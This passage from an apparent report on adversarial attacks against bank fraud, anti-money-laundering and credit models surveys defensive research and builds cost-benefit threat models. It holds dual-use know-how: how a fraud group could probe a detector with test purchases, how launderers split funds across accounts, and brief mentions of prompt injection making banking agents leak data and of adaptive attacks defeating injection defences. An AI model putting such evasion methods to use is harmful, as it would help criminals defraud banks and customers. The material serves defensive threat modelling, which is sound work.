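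The scarcity of public reports is weak evidence that attacks on financial models are rare. Suppose criminals deliberately attacked financial models 1,000 times a year, banks recognised 5% of these incidents as attacks on the models, and 1% of the recognised cases became public. The public would hear of one case every two years on average. These rates are invented, but nobody can rule them out from a catalogue of incidents.

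A bank can learn more from searching its own logs if it first tests how well the search works. It could insert artificial sequences of probing payments into a copy of the logs, count how many its analysts find, and then search the real logs in the same way. Finding no real sequences would be reasonable evidence that nobody is probing the bank's model in that manner if the analysts had found 90 of 100 artificial ones, but very weak evidence if they had found only ten.

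## How much defensive research on finance exists

Researchers who study attacks on fraud detectors often describe the subject as neglected. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that the research community has "largely ignored" card-fraud detection, and Lunghi's thesis mentions "only a handful of works". Both remarks come from the same researcher, so they amount to one informed opinion. Counting studies is a better test, although the result depends heavily on which studies are included.

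### Counting the studies

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) present the first systematic review of attacks on models that use tabular data in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. They searched four academic databases and Google Scholar, followed citations, and kept 53 studies. Of these, 24 proposed general methods, 19 concerned cybersecurity, five finance, and five other uses, such as industrial control systems. Three of the five finance studies covered attacks on fraud or payment models, one covered attacks on credit scoring, and none covered attacks on money-laundering monitors.

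Only 19 of the 53 studies tested their attack against any defence, and 18 of those used adversarial training. Another 15 mentioned defences without testing one. A single study, the overdraft experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues, measured success by the money the bank would lose.

These figures show that researchers who invent attacks seldom test them on defended models. They don't measure how much defensive research exists, because Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded papers that, like Feedzai's work on hardening gradient-boosted trees, were mainly about defence.

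The figure of five is also too low for finance. The review classes MOEVA, CAPGD, CAA and the cost-based attack by Kireev and colleagues as general methods, though their developers tested them on loans or payments. Adding them brings finance to at least nine. The review also left out attacks that start from raw data, before anyone calculates the model's features. This rule excludes some of the most realistic work on finance, and may be why the review omits a 2020 study of bank payments by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, who argued that a fraudster controls the payment and not the features.

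Different searches can find very different studies. Niewzwaag and colleagues name, as examples, four earlier studies of adversarial machine learning in credit, only one of which tested several attacks. None of the four is in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which includes one other credit study.

A rough tally of studies that tested a defence gives a more direct answer:

- **Fraud: at least five.** They are the studies by Kireev, Paladini, Melo and their colleagues, a comparison of robust decision trees, and FraudBench.
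- **Credit: at least seven.** Kireev and colleagues and FraudBench count here too, along with work by Sarkar, Simonetto, Straus, Baviskar, Niewzwaag and their co-authors.
- **Money laundering: one.** Heijmans and colleagues trained a graph network to withstand rerouted transfers.

That makes 11 different studies. A wider search would find more, but probably not enough to change the order.

A few research groups produced much of this work. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg wrote the review and also developed CoEvA2, MOEVA, CAPGD and TabularBench. *Foe for Fraud*, FraudBench and the fintech survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* share an author at the University of Sydney. The main studies of attacks on Italian bank payments come from the Politecnico di Milano. Agreement between papers from one group is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. The field could also shrink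 noticeably if one of these groups moved to another subject.

### What the fintech survey adds

The 2026 fintech survey by Zeng and colleagues covers both attacks and defences. It describes 17 types of attack: three of data poisoning, three of model poisoning, four of evasion, four of prompt injection and three that use deepfakes. It groups them by method and by stage of a model's life, so it has no separate counts for fraud, money laundering and credit.

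Several of the examples in the list of 17 types come from outside finance, so the list can make the research look more complete than it is. One poisoning attack targeted a system that recommends cloud services, and another disrupted the grouping of images and text. Zeng and colleagues argue that these methods would transfer to financial data, which is plausible but untested. In an example closer to finance, flipping 5% of the training labels cut the recall of an insurance fraud detector from 88% to 47%.

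Zeng and colleagues give defences less attention than attacks in their survey. They find no effective defence in the two studies they use to explain feature poisoning, and they say defences against malicious training records are under-explored. They also warn that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of in real financial operations.

### Which attacks researchers have tried on which models

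The table shows the most realistic data that researchers have used for each combination. "Real" means an institution's own records or a live system, "public" means data that anyone can obtain, and "synthetic" means data from a simulator.

| Attack | Fraud models | Money-laundering models | Credit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Real: Carminati and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues, Melo and colleagues | Synthetic: Heijmans and colleagues | Real: Ghamizi and colleagues |
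| Poisoning, including backdoors | Real transfers with artificial frauds: Paladini and colleagues | Public: a 2020 backdoor study on Bitcoin transactions | Public: Pleiter and colleagues |
| Model extraction | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Membership inference | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Prompt injection | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The empty rows are the least certain part of the table. Dyrmishi and colleagues' review covered only evasion, and the fintech survey has no category for model extraction or membership inference, so neither would have included studies of those attacks. A dedicated search might fill some of these cells.

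Some experiments come close. Paladini and colleagues trained a substitute for a bank's detector, but this was not model extraction because they did not train it on the detector's outputs. The fintech survey describes an attack that made language-model agents leak personal data while doing banking tasks. Those agents were not reviewing fraud alerts or loan applications, but a bank planning to use agents for either task should still take the result seriously.

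### Comparison with images, malware and intrusion detection

#### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark fixes the data, the attack and the scoring so that results from different papers are comparable. Image research has had such benchmarks for years, including RobustBench and ARES. Zeng and colleagues, who built FraudBench, describe research on evading fraud detectors as fragmented across datasets, models, attacks, defences and measures. The earlier Fraud Dataset Benchmark put several fraud datasets into a common format, but only to measure detection in the absence of attacks.

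Before FraudBench, Biarese had already attempted a common test in *AdvBench*, a framework for evaluating attacks on fraud detectors, but it was a master's thesis from 2022–23. TabularBench followed in 2024 and included loans, but covered only neural networks.

Finance compares better with cybersecurity on shared data. Only five of the 61 datasets in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues appear in more than four studies. Two are financial (Lending Club loans and IEEE-CIS payments), and the other three cover botnets, phishing websites and network intrusion. Both fields therefore have common data, but this is not enough if each team sets its own rules about what an attacker can change.

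#### Certified defences

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee, as randomised smoothing does for images. Heijmans and colleagues also cite certificates for graph networks, but these apply to simple graphs, not multigraphs. A certificate for a simple graph cannot describe an attack that reroutes only one of the ten payments that A makes to B.

Defensive research on finance does not appear to be behind that on intrusion detection. The only defences that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, in cybersecurity or elsewhere, are adversarial training and a variant of it, a detector for altered inputs, and extra constraints on the data, none of which provides a certificate of robustness.

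Gradient-boosted trees could be a good place to start, because a simple bound is easy to calculate. Suppose the fraud score is the sum of the scores $f_t$ from each tree, and $A(x)$ is the set of records that an attacker could make from payment $x$. Then

$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\sum_t f_t(x')\;\ge\;\sum_t\,\min_{x'\in A(x)} f_t(x').$$

The right-hand side adds up the lowest scores that the attacker could get from each tree separately. Suppose three trees give a payment scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the bank flags any payment with a total above 1.2. If changing the amount by up to \$10 could lower the first score to 0.7 and the second to 0.4 but would not affect the third, the total could not fall below 1.6, so no such change would get the payment past the detector.

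If the bound falls below 1.2, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no single change that lowers every tree's score at once. The bank must also account for how each change affects averages and other calculated features. With hundreds of trees, the bound may be too loose to be useful, but a fraud team could check this on its own model with fairly little effort.

#### Attacks adapted to the defence

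Image researchers already test defences with adaptive attacks, and language model researchers now run similar tests. The fintech survey describes a method that builds the defence into the attacker's search, so that the injected text still works after the defence has rephrased it. This method defeated existing defences against indirect prompt injection.

In finance, Paladini and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who knew everything about the detector, but researchers more often test a defence only with the attack they used to train it.

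One defence in the review, by Simonetto and colleagues, adds yes-or-no columns to the data, each calculated from two existing columns. For example, a new column might contain a 1 if exactly one of an applicant's income and debt is above average. An attack that changes the income but not the new column can produce an inconsistent record. But as with loan instalments, the lender's software would calculate the column for a real applicant, so testing the defence requires an attack that also updates the column.

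Lenders could borrow an idea from intrusion detection. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a detector with three models. The first uses features an attacker can change directly, the second uses features that depend on those, and the third uses features the attacker cannot change. For a loan, these might be stated income, debt-to-income ratio, and credit bureau records. If the first model rates an applicant as safe and the third rates them as risky, the lender could check the application by hand.

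#### Tests on live systems

Researchers have tested live systems in other fields more openly. In LiveBugger, a project covered by the fintech survey, researchers sent synthetic faces to commercial identity-checking services and got past many of the checks. Others have studied a malware detector in production and the phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify.

No published study seems to have compared a fraud, money-laundering or credit model in live use before and after someone strengthened it against attack. The closest example for a fraud model is the live test by Cartella and colleagues, but it measured an attack rather than a defence. Feedzai tested a defence on real payments, but used stored data.

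### Why the gap might exist

Data secrecy explains why the tests are unrealistic, since outsiders must use anonymised payments or simulations, better than it explains the shortage of defensive research. It is still the most common explanation for that shortage, and Lunghi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that confidentiality stops fraud researchers from sharing results. But ordinary fraud detection faces the same obstacle and attracts plenty of research. *Year-over-Year Developments in Financial Fraud Detection via Deep Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 studies from 2019 onwards on deep learning alone. Its search rules differ from those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but secrecy clearly does not prevent research on fraud models.

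Late labels are a weaker explanation for the shortage of defence studies on fraud and credit, because the labels in public datasets are already settled. They better explain the shortage in money laundering, which has the worst labels and the fewest defence studies. Even there, researchers can find substitutes for laundering labels. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* added insurance fraud claims to the training data, where they were about ten times as common as recorded laundering cases, and detection of laundering improved. Nobody has tried the same approach with adversarial training, which also needs known criminal cases.

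Researchers have attacked tree models even though methods that need a gradient are hard to use on them. All five finance studies in the review used black-box attacks, which also work on trees. The difficulty with gradients is a more convincing explanation for the gap in research on defences, since most adversarial training relies on gradients. Feedzai's results show that adversarial training can also work on trees, though with more effort.

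The last explanation is that firms have little incentive to publish. Describing a weakness may help criminals, and describing a good defence gives away an advantage. Payment companies do publish papers on fraud detection, so their reluctance would have to be specific to attacks. Cartella and colleagues kept the details of their live system confidential, which is consistent with this explanation. The figures on code sharing do not support it, since two of the seven finance attacks in the review's tables have public code, almost the same share as the seven of 25 in cybersecurity. However, these figures cover only researchers who chose to publish, so we can infer little from them about banks that did not.

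### Defensive work under other names

The strongest objection to all these counts is that fraud teams have always defended against people who adapt, a problem they usually call concept drift. A study of how quickly a detector recovers from a new type of fraud may help a bank more than another attack on anonymised card data, but neither survey would include it. The fintech survey explicitly excludes work that uses AI for defence without analysing the AI's own weaknesses.

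*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) also describes fraud detectors that use reinforcement learning to update their rules as criminals change tactics, such as the way they test stolen cards. The paper suggests that these systems could anticipate new tactics instead of reacting after losses.

Whether this counts as defensive research depends on how the detector is tested. If it learns from records of past fraud, the criminals in the data cannot respond to it, so the result shows only how well it follows changes that have already happened. To test defence, researchers would need to let the attacker see some of the new detector's decisions and try again. They already have the parts for such an experiment, since they have also used reinforcement learning to model a thief who tries to earn as much as possible from a set of stolen cards.

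Research on streaming data has a similar limitation. Some studies consider an attacker who sees records one at a time and must decide immediately and irrevocably whether to attack. According to Lunghi and colleagues, these studies leave out delayed feedback and features hidden from the attacker, while research on bank fraud covers hidden features but not streaming. As of 2023, neither line of research covered the whole problem that a card issuer faces.

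Banks and their suppliers may also do defensive work that they don't publish. Feedzai's paper shows that at least one supplier had the data and skills for such work, and others may have done it too. Most organisations in the 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues lacked tools to protect their models, which suggests that unpublished work is limited, but the survey was not restricted to banks, so the amount is unknown. Unpublished work also does little for a small lender, which cannot copy or check a defence that another company keeps secret.

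### What has changed since mid-2025

The gap is narrower than the review suggests, because three studies have appeared since, between August and October 2026. FraudBench gives fraud and credit researchers a shared test with public code and rules about what an attacker can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether training a credit model against one attack helps against others. Heijmans and colleagues published the first attack and defence for the multigraph networks used to detect money laundering. It is too early to know whether other teams will adopt the benchmark or reproduce the results.

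The improvement is mostly in method. All three studies used public or synthetic data, none offers a certified defence, and none tested a live system. Their main defence is still adversarial training, as it was in the older work. A bank can now design a better experiment than it could in early 2025, but it has hardly any new evidence about how a defended model performs with real customers and criminals.

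## Building a threat model from attacker costs and gains

Most experiments on financial models report how often an attack succeeds. A criminal also cares what each attempt costs and earns. A bank that estimates these costs and earnings can judge which attacks deserve its attention, even if it has no record of past ones.

### Attackers who compare cost with gain

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary looks for the cheapest change that gets a malicious item $x$ past the classifier, and makes the change only if

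$$W(x,x')<\Delta U.$$

Here $W(x,x')$ is the total cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and $\Delta U$ is how much more the adversary earns when the item passes than when the classifier catches it.

The researchers tested this on 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam. Their simulated spammer earned 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost one point for each word added to disguise it. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, designed to account for the attack, missed only 93. For each email, it estimated the chance that a spammer had produced the text by disguising another message with as few added words as possible.

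This result overstates how well the defence would work, because each side knew the other's costs and the filter was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer chose words. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never settled. The spammer dropped words that had stopped working, the next filter learned to treat them as harmless again, and the spammer went back to them. A bank that trains its fraud detector only on recent fraud could fall into the same cycle, so it should keep examples of old methods in its training data.

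### Setting the rule first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied similar reasoning to people who may be breaking no rules, such as loan applicants. A lender publishes a rule $f$, and an applicant with features $x$ then chooses the $x'$ that maximises

$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as −1, so approval is worth 2 and the applicant changes nothing unless the change costs less than that.

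The lender has to commit to a rule first, but it can choose one with the applicant's response in mind. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, give a simple formula for a score that is a weighted sum. If the right threshold for unaltered applications is $b$, the lender should raise it to

$$b_s=b+\beta\max_j\frac{w_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

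Approval is worth $\beta$ to the applicant, and raising feature $j$ by one unit costs $\alpha_j$ and adds $w_j$ points to the score. Suppose approval is worth \$300 and the cheapest way to gain a point costs \$25. An applicant will buy up to 12 points, so a lender that would otherwise approve scores of 600 should require 612. Applicants who would have scored at least 600 without buying points can reach the new threshold for \$300 or less, while anyone else would have to spend more than approval is worth.

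This protection makes honest applicants pay for loans they already deserved. Someone with a true score of 600 now has to spend \$300 to get one, a problem that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also describes. Costs can also differ between groups. If a point costs some applicants \$50, they will buy at most six, so a good applicant who starts at 603 cannot profitably reach 612. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) explains that the encouraging results of Hardt and colleagues do not hold in this case.

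Raising the threshold also fails against serious fraud. A person who plans to disappear with a \$10,000 loan could afford 400 points at \$25 each, and a threshold of 1,000 would exclude nearly every honest borrower. The lender has to make deception more expensive instead, for example by checking stated incomes.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* gives efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers. Secrecy can also harm a lender, according to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), because people respond to what they believe the rule is. A good applicant who underestimates the threshold might stop improving their score a few points short, and the lender would lose a sound loan. Wrong guesses matter less to a fraud team, because a thief who guesses wrong is refused.

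### Gaming and honest improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes both. In credit, the two can produce identical records. If one applicant pays off a credit card by spending less, and another pays it off the day before applying with money borrowed from a relative, the credit bureau's file shows the same lower balance for both, but only the first applicant has become a safer borrower.

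Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. In past loan records, people with low balances repay more often, but this does not establish that lowering a balance makes someone more likely to repay. A lender could learn more by checking balances again a few months after approval.

If some of the changes are real improvements, raising the threshold by the full amount is too harsh. For a single score, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best threshold lies between the ordinary one and the fully raised one, so between 600 and 612 in the example. Whether people improve or manipulate depends partly on prices. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve when improvement is cheap and manipulate when it is expensive.

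Card fraud is simpler in this respect, because no choice of amount or shop turns a stolen card into a genuine payment.

### When the costs are unknown

A bank rarely knows what it costs a person to change the data its model uses. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that for any error in the assumed costs, however small, there is some population on which a rule that would be perfect if those costs were correct does no better than guessing. They recommend choosing the rule that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible costs.

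That population was designed to be difficult, and experimental results are more encouraging. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were quite inaccurate.

Costs can also be measured. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that imitated lenders who score borrowers by their phone use. They paid people to change particular habits and found, for example, that outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as having a given trait, such as a high income. Telling people how the rule worked reduced the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average, but reduced the performance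 of a model built around the measured costs by only about 8%. The rewards were small, so people seeking a large loan might go to more trouble.

A lender can also learn from how applicants respond each time it changes its rule, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes. This would be slow in lending, where the true outcome can take a year to become known.

Kireev and colleagues explain that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with cheap options also withstands one with expensive options. This works better for fraud detection than for credit, where a lender that underestimates the cost of manipulation will set the threshold too high and refuse good applicants.

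People also depart from these calculations. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that manipulation differs substantially from what a model of rational behaviour predicts. Estimates of cost and gain are therefore more useful for ranking threats than for predicting the number of attacks.

### Listing the threats with STRIDE

Before ranking threats, a bank has to find them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and considers each kind at every point. For a card-fraud detector, the team might find:

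- **Spoofing**, a false claim of identity: a thief pays with someone else's card.
- **Tampering**, an unauthorised change to data: an employee relabels frauds as genuine.
- **Repudiation**, denying one's own action: a cardholder disputes a purchase they made.
- **Information disclosure**, a leak of sensitive data: a supplier's engineer copies exact fraud scores.
- **Denial of service**, overloading a system: a gang sets off more alarms than investigators can handle.
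- **Elevation of privilege**, gaining rights one should not have: an intruder becomes able to change the threshold.

A team using this list could easily miss evasion, because it involves no break-in. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and outputs. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) compare evasion to elevation of privilege, on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model.

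The guide by Marshall and colleagues, also from Microsoft, adds questions for machine learning about how the team would notice wrong outputs that cause no error reports, whether the model returns raw confidence scores, and whether the team could go back to an earlier version after an attack. They call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, whereas Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the greater danger in card fraud detection. A bank can test both views against its own estimates of an attacker's costs and gains.

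### A worked example: card fraud

The bank first lists what it wants to protect: the money in each payment, honest customers' ability to pay, the training labels, the model and its thresholds, and customers' records. It then describes each attacker. All amounts and rates in the examples below are invented, and a bank should substitute its own.

| Attacker | Can change | Sees | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
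| Lone fraudster with 20 stolen cards | Amount, time, shop | Approval or refusal | \$30 a card | Goods that resell for up to \$200 |
| Organised group with 1,600 cards | The same, plus devices and delivery addresses | Results across many cards | \$30 a card, plus labour | The same for each purchase |
| Insider | Labels, thresholds, lists of exempt cards | Exact scores | Risk of dismissal and prison | A bribe |
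| Someone who has compromised a supplier | Model files and updates | Exact scores, perhaps at several banks | A break-in or a bribe | Access to sell to fraud groups |

#### When evasion pays

Suppose the detector stops 71% of ordinary fraud. The other 29% of stolen cards each yield goods that resell for \$200, so the average card brings in \$58. A group that has learned to evade the detector gets 50% of its purchases through, but has to buy goods that resell for only \$160. Its average card brings in \$80, which is \$22 more.

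The group first has to learn what the detector accepts. Assume this takes 400 small test purchases that earn nothing, a card lasts for four of them, and the labour costs \$3,000. If the group has $N$ cards and uses $k$ of them for tests, its gain over ordinary fraud in dollars is

$$22(N-k)-58k-3{,}000.$$

If the group has 1,600 cards and uses 100 of them for tests, it gains \$24,200. It would need 500 cards to break even, so the lone fraudster does better with ordinary fraud.

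The price of a card doesn't affect this comparison because the group buys the same number either way. But a higher price could push groups towards evasion. At \$60 a card, the group would lose \$2 per card on ordinary fraud but still earn \$21,000 in total from evasion.

#### Query limits and delayed answers

The bank could allow each card only one purchase from a new shop until the cardholder confirms it. Each card would then provide one test, so the group would need 400 cards to learn the same amount.

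The bank could instead delay its answer. Suppose the group runs its tests in ten rounds, each based on the results of the last, and spreads its other cards evenly over 30 days. At the end of the 30 days, the bank changes its detector and the group's knowledge becomes useless. With a two-day delay, learning takes 20 days, and the group commits ordinary fraud during that time.

| Bank's policy | Cards used for tests | Cards used for evasion | Gain over ordinary fraud |
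|---|---|---|---|
| Instant answer, four tests a card | 100 | 1,500 | \$24,200 |
| Instant answer, one test a card | 400 | 1,200 | \$200 |
| Two-day delay, four tests a card | 100 | 500 | \$2,200 |
| Two-day delay, one test a card | 400 | 400 | −\$17,400 |

Either measure removes most of the incentive, and together they make evasion a clear loss. Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar control, a minimum time between queries, because it slows an attacker who needs several attempts.

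A delay works only if it hides the detector's decision from the group. If the bank holds only suspicious payments, the group learns from a hold that the payment looked suspicious, so the bank would also have to hold some ordinary payments, which would annoy honest customers. The bank also has to keep changing the detector. If the detector stayed the same for 90 days and the group spread the use of its cards over that period, the group's gain with a two-day delay would be about \$16,900.

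Neither measure stops a group that can practise on a substitute model, which Marshall and colleagues warn may leave no visible trace.

The bank will probably be least sure of the 50% success rate. With instant answers and four tests per card, evasion would barely break even at a 40% success rate. The bank can therefore ask its testers whether they can get more than 40% of frauds through with 400 queries.

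The bank can also work out how much a control is worth. If stolen goods resell for half their price, evasion by this group costs the bank and its merchants about \$240,000 a month, compared with \$186,000 for ordinary fraud. A control that removes the incentive to evade is therefore worth up to \$54,000 a month for each such group, minus the cost of any harm it does to honest customers.

Insiders could do more damage per card. If an employee exempted 500 cards from checks and 95% of purchases then succeeded, a fraud group would make \$66,000 more from those cards than through ordinary fraud, so it could afford a substantial bribe.

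#### The three most serious threats

The codes in the table come from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

| Threat | Entry | Evidence | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group learns from refusals what the detector accepts | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025 | Moderate: experiments on real and simulated payments, but no publicly confirmed case | Give testers 400 queries and only the fields a thief controls | Limit unconfirmed purchases from new shops; look for patterns across cards |
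| Undisputed frauds teach the next model to accept similar ones | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | Limited: simulated attacks on real bank transfers | Add mislabelled frauds to a copy of the data, retrain, and measure recall | Compare each new model with an older one before release |
| An insider or supplier alters the model | Model poisoning, NISTAML.026, or NISTAML.051 through a supplier | Weak for finance: mainly experiments with backdoors in training data | Plant a harmless change in a test copy and see whether reviewers find it | Require two people to approve changes; test updates on private cases |

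An insider who only edits the list of exempt cards has not attacked the model, so none of these codes fits well. STRIDE still classifies the edit as tampering, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### Where laundering and credit differ

A launderer can often save money without testing the monitor. Suppose an account costs \$500 to obtain, the launderer moves \$20,000 through it, and the bank freezes 10% of such accounts with the money inside. The expected cost is \$2,500. If the launderer splits the money between two accounts and the chance of a freeze drops to 4% for each, the expected cost falls to \$1,800. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes fraudsters adapting in a similar way, by replacing one large transaction with many small ones.

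A query limit has no effect here, but stricter checks on new accounts can make splitting the money unprofitable by raising the cost of each account above \$1,200. The bank cannot value these checks by its own fraud losses, because missed laundering may cost it nothing until a regulator imposes a penalty.

In credit fraud, one successful application can pay for many failed ones. If a stolen identity and forged documents cost \$400 per attempt, a fraudster seeking a \$10,000 loan makes a profit whenever more than 4% of attempts succeed. Limiting each person to a few applications would not help much, because the fraudster uses a new identity each time. Checks on identity and income help more, because they raise the cost of each attempt and lower the success rate.

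| Model and threat | Entry | Evidence | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering: spreading money over more accounts | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Limited: mostly simulated networks | Insert split schemes into a copy of the system | Check new accounts more strictly; review some unflagged accounts at random |
| Laundering: false documents get alarms dismissed, and the labels mislead the next model | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | Weak: inferred from experiments on fraud | Give analysts test cases with forged documents | Have a second analyst recheck a sample of dismissals |
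| Laundering: an employee leaks the thresholds | None; information disclosure in STRIDE | Weak: a search at one Danish bank found no clear sign | Look for a surplus of payments just below each threshold | Restrict and log access to thresholds |
| Credit: an applicant changes false answers until one set passes | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025 | Strong on public loan data, weak for real applicants | Submit a fixed number of test applications | Check income against payroll deposits |
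| Credit: a broker copies the model | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Weak: calculations for simple models | Train a substitute on the lender's answers | Show price bands; compare applications across clients |
| Credit: a supplier plants a hidden trigger | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023 | Moderate: experiments on public loan data | Plant a trigger in a copy and try to find it | Restrict and log changes to training data |

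### Who owns the threat model and when to revise it

Marshall and colleagues wrote their guide so that security engineers and data scientists, who usually have different skills, could discuss threats without learning each other's jobs. A bank also needs people who know what criminals pay and earn. For card payments, those people work in the fraud team, which can also change thresholds and limits quickly. The fraud team should therefore own the card-payment threat model, with one named manager responsible. The anti-money-laundering and credit-risk teams are the natural owners of the other two models.

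The security team should write the entries on insiders, suppliers and stolen data. Model risk staff should challenge the estimates, check that the tests follow the threat model, and report threats that the owner has decided to accept. If they also wrote the threat model, nobody independent could review it. A small bank without separate teams could ask an outside specialist to do the review.

The owner should revise the threat model at least once a year, and sooner when something changes who can attack or what attackers can learn. Examples include a new payment channel, a new supplier, a feature that customers can edit, and a loan form that starts giving instant quotes. An unexplained fall in recall, a confirmed attack or a suspected leak should also prompt a revision.

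The fraud team should also recalculate whenever researchers publish an attack that needs far fewer queries, or its own testers find one. Under the one-test limit, a method that needed 40 tests instead of 400 would raise the group's gain from \$200 to \$29,000, even with the labour cost unchanged, while free labour would raise it only to \$3,200.
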